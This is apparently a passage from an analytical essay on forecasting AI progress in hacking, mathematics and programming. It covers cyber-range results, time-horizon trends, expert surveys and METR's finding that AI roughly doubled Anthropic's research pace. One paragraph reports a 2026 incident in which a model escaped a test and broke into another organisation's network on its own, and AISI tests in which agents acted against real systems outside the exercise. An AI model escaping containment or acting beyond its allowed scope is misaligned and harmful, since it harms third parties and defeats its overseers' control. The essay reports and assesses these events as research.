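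AI's advantage over people without training is better established. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports an experiment in which people had eight hours to work on hard capture-the-flag problems and could ask August 2025 chatbots for help. Even some participants with a security background struggled. By the time RAND published the results, people with no expertise could solve all these problems with AI agents.

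### What changes when somebody is watching

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The older ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The lack of active defenders is the most important limitation of the results, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice and respond to it.

Suppose a model never fails at any of 32 steps, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step and shutting the model out. The model then completes 0.95³², or 19%, of its attacks. If the chance of detection is 1% per step, it completes 72%. Detection also makes retries less likely to succeed. On a range, where failures have no consequences, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but a company that detects the first attempt may repair the weakness before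 the second.

Irregular's tests include evading monitoring tools, but defence also depends on people, who may connect two harmless-looking events or disconnect a machine as a precaution. The range results therefore can't show how often attacks would succeed against a company with a good security team.

Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Many real organisations are easier targets because they leave known flaws unfixed. According to the NCSC, even hackers linked to foreign states often get in this way (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

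### Time horizons for hacking

Researchers have also applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, using single tasks instead of whole attacks.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), by Sean Peters, was among the first studies to measure the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. Peters combined five benchmarks, with tasks that he estimated would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. He found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 6 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every five months. He called the work a rough research note that he had done mainly to learn.

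The weakest part of Peters's study was its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. He based many of them on Cybench's times for the fastest team, which aren't comparable with an ordinary expert's. In a discussion of the results, he agreed that this could explain much of why his time horizons were so far below METR's for software. That November, in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) asked security professionals to help estimate times for a larger study.

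Lyptus Research later did a study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had time horizons of about three hours.

The increase from 6 minutes to 3 hours is almost five doublings. If it were all due to better models, their horizon would have doubled about every six weeks between the two studies, much faster than either study found. Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured human time.

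AISI timed experts on more than a third of its own tasks and uses experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It reports the time horizon at 80% success, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

| Study | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
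| AISI, November 2025 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Not listed here, because AISI published a trend | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon greatly exceeded AISI's trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a doubling time of 8 months gives about 30 minutes for April 2026, and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 45 minutes. The trend for the best models would have been somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking. But Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

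Those successes also mean the tasks can no longer measure the best models. The longest task takes 12 hours, and few people have attempted the six longest. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The token limit has a large effect on the measured time horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

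### Extending the trend to 2030

February 2030 is 48 months after the models in the Lyptus study. At 5.7 months per doubling, the horizon would double 8.4 times by then and grow by a factor of about 340. Starting from 3.1 hours, it would reach about 1,060 hours, or half a working year. Other reasonable choices give very different figures:

| Doubling time | Starting from 3.1 hours | Starting from 10.5 hours |
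|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 92 hours | 310 hours |
| 5.7 months | 1,060 hours | 3,600 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3,700 hours | 12,500 hours |

The highest figure is 135 times the lowest, and the true uncertainty is greater because AISI calculated its doubling time at 80% success on different tasks. All the figures also depend on the assumption that a trend measured on tasks that take up to about a day will continue for tasks that take months, which nobody has tested.

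The low figures already look doubtful. At 9.8 months per doubling, a 3.1-hour horizon would take more than two years to reach 20 hours. In 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, in 6 of 10 runs. It had up to 50 times as many tokens as the models in the Lyptus study, and a network with a planted attack route is easier to break into than a real one. Even so, the middle and bottom rows deserve more weight.

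Like METR's horizons, these can't give a date for superhuman performance, and they also leave out defenders entirely.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of training data

Developers can partly choose how much hacking ability a model has, although extending a trend line assumes that this ability rises with each model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

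The filter therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, about a sixth. If the predecessor came out about three months earlier, as Kimi K3 did, scores were rising by roughly 19 points a month, and filtering set Moonshot back about two weeks. Scores near 100% are harder to raise, so comparing the odds of success is fairer, and gives a delay of just under a month.

Filtering could have a larger effect on long attacks. If each attack had ten steps as hard as the average test question, the model would complete 37% of attacks without the filter and 12% with it. Filtering might therefore push back the forecast date for complete attacks by more than one would expect from the test score.

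However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, so other people could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and thinks this gap has broadly held. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap continues to hold, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. Running the open-weight model on Zero Energy would show whether this forecast is right. Even if AI progress doesn't slow generally, the forecast could be wrong if more developers filter their data.

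### Forecasts of autonomous attacks

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of 25% to 35% on the British government's scale. The NCSC expected that skilled people would still need to be involved. It didn't define "advanced" or say what event would prove the forecast wrong.

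If a test counts, Zero Energy probably proved the forecast wrong, despite the models' head start. Real incidents also suggest it was wrong, though less clearly. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 spying campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, and a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped from a test, found new vulnerabilities and broke into another organisation's working network by itself. In AISI's own tests that month, some agents acted against real people and systems outside the exercise. AISI says these tests comprised 122 runs with seven models. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them in October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

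These incidents show that agents can break into real systems without step-by-step human direction. They are weaker evidence of expert skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models that reached real systems during tests that summer used basic means. The NCSC could reply that its forecast was about attackers, and that an accident during a test isn't an attack. Even if the forecast failed, events with a 25% to 35% chance should happen about three times in ten.

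In its November 2026 forecasts, which extend to 2028, the NCSC says criminals are "highly likely" (80% to 90%) to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. Investigators could check this if they agreed on how much malware must rely on AI to count as "AI-powered". The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in their operations, which outsiders could hardly check. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a third NCSC forecast, that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. All three forecasts could come true without AI exceeding human experts.

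Steinhardt forecasts superhuman hacking by 2030 but doesn't specify the human standard AI would have to exceed. OpenAI's criterion for "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, is more precise. A model can meet it by devising and carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level, and AISI says its own results support this. However, the criterion doesn't compare the model with people, and it is debatable whether Zero Energy was "well-defended", since it had no security team.

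AISI also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI too, so better attackers don't necessarily mean more successful attacks. In a two-week trial, AISI had models search a copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and fixed several real ones. The NCSC says a similar project found hundreds of possible problems in live government systems. RAND criticizes tests that measure only attack for leaving out defenders' use of AI.

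Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the system that holds its patients' records. In November the NCSC wrote that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network and can monitor and change it, though they would need investment and discipline to benefit. The two claims are compatible if defenders have the better position but are slower to use it.

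So far attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. An agent doesn't have to be better than an expert to endanger organisations that neglect basic repairs, because it can attack many more of these organisations than an expert has time for.

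## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AISI expected its hardest cyber range to stay unsolved for much longer than it did. One institute's mistake may be bad luck, but surveys of hundreds or thousands of people can show whether a whole group errs in one direction. Large surveys since 2016 have covered mathematics and programming fairly well, and hacking much less.

### The AI Impacts surveys

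AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each to take part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents, according to AI Impacts.

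Because the response rate was low, people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented. Senior researchers are underrepresented, since those with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher on the list.

Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts combined the answers in three steps:

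1. It fitted a curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time. The curve is a gamma distribution, which allows for a long tail of late dates.
2. It averaged everybody's curves, year by year.
3. It reported the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Averaging respondents' probabilities and finding the year when the average reaches 50% can give a different date from taking the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, a 50% and a 4% chance of happening by 2040. The middle respondent's median is 2040, but the average probability by then is only 48%, so the combined date is slightly later.

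In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four of them, which gave about 250 answers per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced AI companies could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents gave earlier dates than in 2022 for most of the tasks that were in both surveys.

The mathematics forecasts from 2016 were far too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2066 as the median year for AI to prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 2051 for it to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a North American contest for university students. OpenAI's unit-distance result, which many mathematicians think fit for the *Annals*, came in May 2026, 40 years before the median forecast. Systems that can produce such results and get full marks at the Olympiad could almost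 certainly match the top Putnam competitors too.

The respondents also expected AI to take 15 years to go from solving contest problems to proving publishable theorems. AI actually went from Olympiad gold to solving open research problems in about a year.

At least one forecast from 2016 was too early rather than too late. The respondents expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, but this had not happened when Asterisk compiled its list.

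### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asked two groups of respondents different questions about the automation of all human work. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". The other forecast when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "full automation of labor". In 2023 the combined median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

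The respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should come no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Perhaps "tasks" made respondents think of work at a computer and "occupations" made them think of surgeons and roofers, but the survey can't show whether this is the reason.

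Both medians had been later in the 2022 survey, at 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The shift is good evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but the surveys are poor evidence of when machines will do all human work. Changing the wording of the question moved the date much more than 14 months of AI progress moved the median for high-level machine intelligence.

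Neither date is much evidence of when AI will exceed experts in mathematics, programming or hacking, because both questions include physical work. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect AI to overtake all mathematicians by 2030 but plumbers only in 2090.

### AI Digest's forecasts for the end of 2025

Benchmark scores give forecasters less room for interpretation. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people, around the end of 2024, to predict several scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly after hearing about the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' respondents did.

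The median forecast for FrontierMath in AI Digest's survey was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but this accuracy was partly a coincidence. About a third of the participants answered before OpenAI announced o3. According to Epoch AI, their median was about 30% below the result, while the median of those who answered after the announcement was about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled when AI Digest combined the two groups.

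The later group may have been too optimistic because o3's announced score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test. o3's best score was 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome of the forecast.

Participants predicted a top score of 62% on Cybench, the set of hacking contest tasks, but the best model scored 82%. Some had ignored the trend in scores and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it might attract scrutiny of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participants did better in predicting OpenAI's own rating of this danger. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium during 2025, and it did.

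The forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 80.9%. They had argued that developers were training hard for this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and different models had together solved 87%. But OpenAI later reviewed the problems and estimated that about 16% were faulty, which may explain much of the miss.

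A separate group of forecasters, 8 to 12 per question, made the same kinds of errors in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. They predicted scores of 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 70.3% on Cybench.

AI Digest's participants could also give an 80% range for each score, and about 130 to 150 did so for each benchmark. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% did. Only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue did, so participants were much too confident about revenue.

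The survey's 2026 edition closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so nobody can fully score them yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike AI Digest, which relied on volunteers, the Forecasting Research Institute chose experts whom policymakers might consult. It has surveyed them about once a month since June 2025. This Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began with 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts receive up to $2,000 a year. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters and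 29 for the public.

#### Mathematics

In the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 31% for the end of that year, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. The public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. The result for 2025 was 40.7%, so the experts were about ten points too low some six months ahead, while AI Digest's participants had been almost exactly right a year ahead. The experts may have been influenced by the lower starting score they had seen, 19%. Their forecast for 2030 also looks far too low, since by June 2026 traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that AI would score at least 80% on these problems before the end of the year.

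Experts who expected rapid progress argued that mathematics suits language models because answers are easy to check. Others thought there was too little high-quality mathematical writing for models to learn from, or that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, believing that it requires a creativity that doesn't come from linguistic patterns. Research results from 2026 clearly favour the experts who expected rapid progress.

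The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis appears to have met this condition in November 2026, about a year after Murphy and colleagues published the forecast. This is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but few people who gave that forecast can have expected it to happen within 15 months.

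#### Programming

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

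A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. Each was therefore worth almost seven points. The leading models had each solved one, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about one more. GPT-5.2 solved five. The small number of problems makes the scores volatile, but it doesn't explain the error in the experts' forecast for 2030.

In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast.

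The groups differed more about when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's slower pace of seven months per doubling, that would take about ten months, and AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. METR's November 2026 results already suggest an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, on harder tasks.

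#### Hacking

LEAP's cybersecurity questions mostly concern damage rather than AI's hacking skill. American losses from online crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expects these losses to be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

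Both figures are surprisingly low. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and another six years at that rate would bring them to $87 billion, which is more than even the experts' forecast for rapid AI progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better defences. The losses are also a poor measure of hacking ability, because many respondents expected them to come from deception, such as fake videos and personalized messages, which doesn't require a break-in.

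#### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers, though experts expected slightly more progress. The public expected less than either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first three surveys, the public's median was lower than the experts' in 71% of comparisons.

Different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between the median forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%), compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. People in the AI industry therefore didn't expect much faster progress than economists did, contrary to their reputation.

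The institute at first misinterpreted the answers to one LEAP question. It had described three scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and that it wouldn't happen. The institute corrected its report after readers complained.

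A later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) specified the human standard better. AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen by then, the overall median is about 2057. This doesn't contradict forecasts that AI will overtake programmers by 2030, because a single job that AI can't do well would delay the AGI date.

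### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third among the 421 participants in AI Digest's survey for 2025. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, including a 24-hour time horizon. By early March she had raised that forecast to over 100 hours, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

The longest time horizon in January was 4.8 hours, for a model released about 13 months before Cotra's deadline. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the long-term rate, the longest would reach about 18 hours by the deadline. With the doubling times METR published that January, it would reach 40 hours, the top of her range, at the rate for models released since 2023 (131 days), and 110 hours at the rate for models released since 2024 (89 days). The latter is close to the "over 100" that she guessed in March.

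Her method of extending the trend was therefore sensible, and most of the difference came from which years she included. The long period contains more data, but the short one reflects current training methods. A forecaster can't know in advance which will predict better.

Neither figure can be judged because METR changed its tasks, but her mathematics forecasts can be. According to Planned Obsolescence, she gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and the perfect scores in July proved her right. She also gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The unit-distance result in May probably proved this wrong, and the October release made it very hard to defend.

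The previous year she had made the opposite error, overestimating nearly every benchmark score except FrontierMath. But she had underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion.

### Whether the errors run one way

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026 | Too slow |
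| AI researchers, 2016 | Matching the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | Almost certainly by 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Digest's participants, around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Same | RE-Bench, where 1 is a strong human solution | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Same | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Same | OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
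| Same | Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Same | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | November 2026 | Probably too slow |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
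| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI can write a paper fit for a top journal | About 20% by the end of 2026 | Probably May 2026 | Too slow |

Most of these errors are predictions that were too late, but the table exaggerates the pattern because the forecasts for distant years that can already be judged are mostly ones that were too late. If researchers predict a milestone for 2066 and it arrives in 2026, the error is clear 40 years before the predicted date. But if they predict one for 2030 and it arrives in 2045, nobody can tell that the forecast was too early until 2030.

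A fairer test uses only forecasts whose date has passed. Of the table's six benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025, two were almost exactly right, three were too slow and one was too fast. That is a much weaker pattern, and the six are related, since any unexpected advance in 2025 would have affected them all. But the delay in seeing errors doesn't explain the size of some long-range errors, since a group with well-judged uncertainty would rarely put a median 50 years away for something that happens in 10.

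Forecasters' accuracy seems to depend on how closely they follow AI as well as how far ahead they look. AI Digest's participants mostly came from an audience interested in AI progress, and their errors over a year were modest. LEAP's experts have more distinguished careers but include many economists and policy specialists, and they have underestimated progress on every benchmark in the table. This comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions at different times.

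Forecasters overestimated some of AI's effects on the world and underestimated others. AI Digest's participants expected too much public concern but only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

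Revenue shows that customers found AI more valuable than forecasters expected, but not that it could do more of an expert's job. None of these surveys asked a question about AI's ability to do that job whose answer is now known, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept AI's code as often as a colleague's. There are therefore too few results on real-world effects to show that forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate them.

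### Whether past accuracy predicted later accuracy

Cotra's record is one reason not to rely on a single good year, and the results of the AI Futures Project staff who wrote *AI 2027* are another. Out of 413 ranked participants in AI Digest's survey, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. According to the AI Futures Project, they did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. They did worst where they expected too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. Someone who generally expects fast progress will rank higher when progress is fast than when it is slow, so a single year's ranking depends partly on how fast progress was that year.

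Accuracy over one year also gave little evidence about who is right about the longer term, since people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance.

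Superforecasters earned their title mostly by predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were about as accurate as domain experts overall, but less accurate on AI. They may have adjusted since then. In the spring of 2026, their forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, and it now looks like the better forecast.

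The AI Impacts surveys are a reason for similar caution about whole groups. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* compared the 2016 forecasts with what happened in the following years, and one reader thought the researchers had done reasonably well. But the reader noticed that respondents in 2022 had predicted several milestones were about five years away, and ChatGPT reached them within months. AI had already passed at least one of them when the survey came out. The reader concluded that the earlier success had been luck. Alternatively, respondents may have answered quickly, without checking what existing systems could do.

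AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so its results can't show whether individual respondents stay accurate over time. LEAP plans to question the same panel every month through 2028, which makes it possible to track this.

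## AI-assisted AI research and the limits on further progress

Most forecasts of AI extend a past rate of progress, so they will predict dates that are too late if AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo made this objection to Steinhardt in 2023, when nobody could measure the effect. In November 2026, METR published an assessment concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

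### How AI can speed up its own improvement

Companies improve their models partly by using more computation and partly by finding better methods. The search for better methods can feed on itself:

1. A researcher thinks of a change to training, such as a new way to choose the text a model learns from.
2. Somebody writes the code for an experiment.
3. The company trains small models with and without the change and compares them.
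4. If the change helps, the company uses it in its next large model.
5. That model helps researchers with the first three steps when they work on its successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting short pieces of chatbot code into their programs to using agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic would call it recursive self-improvement if a model could design and develop its successor without people, but says this hasn't happened yet.

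AI can speed up research long before it exceeds human experts. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking this possibility. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next equally large improvement requires three times as much work as the last one, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow even though AI is helping more than before. If it requires only 1.5 times as much work, it will take three-quarters as long.

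### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

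The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the analysis could include models the company never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

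Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

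Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR took no payment for the assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

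There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models had previously been improving unusually slowly, which would make the later speed-up look larger. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives another possible reason, which is that the company may have tuned its models to the benchmarks. METR's own time horizons for public models don't show a doubling of the pace either, though METR changed its tasks during the year.

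Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

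### Other explanations for the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that Anthropic may simply have caught up with a method OpenAI adopted earlier. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it.

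This explains the timing of the change well, and METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered then. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, its scores should keep rising in 2027 along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper.

Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspects that much of the change was a single jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models. But the trend line in the redrawn chart also rises 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it, so the jump would explain only part of the speed-up.

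### Why a 1.7-fold pace requires much faster researchers

The AI Futures Project calculated that METR's figures imply AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Converting 80% of a doubling to a factor gives this result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

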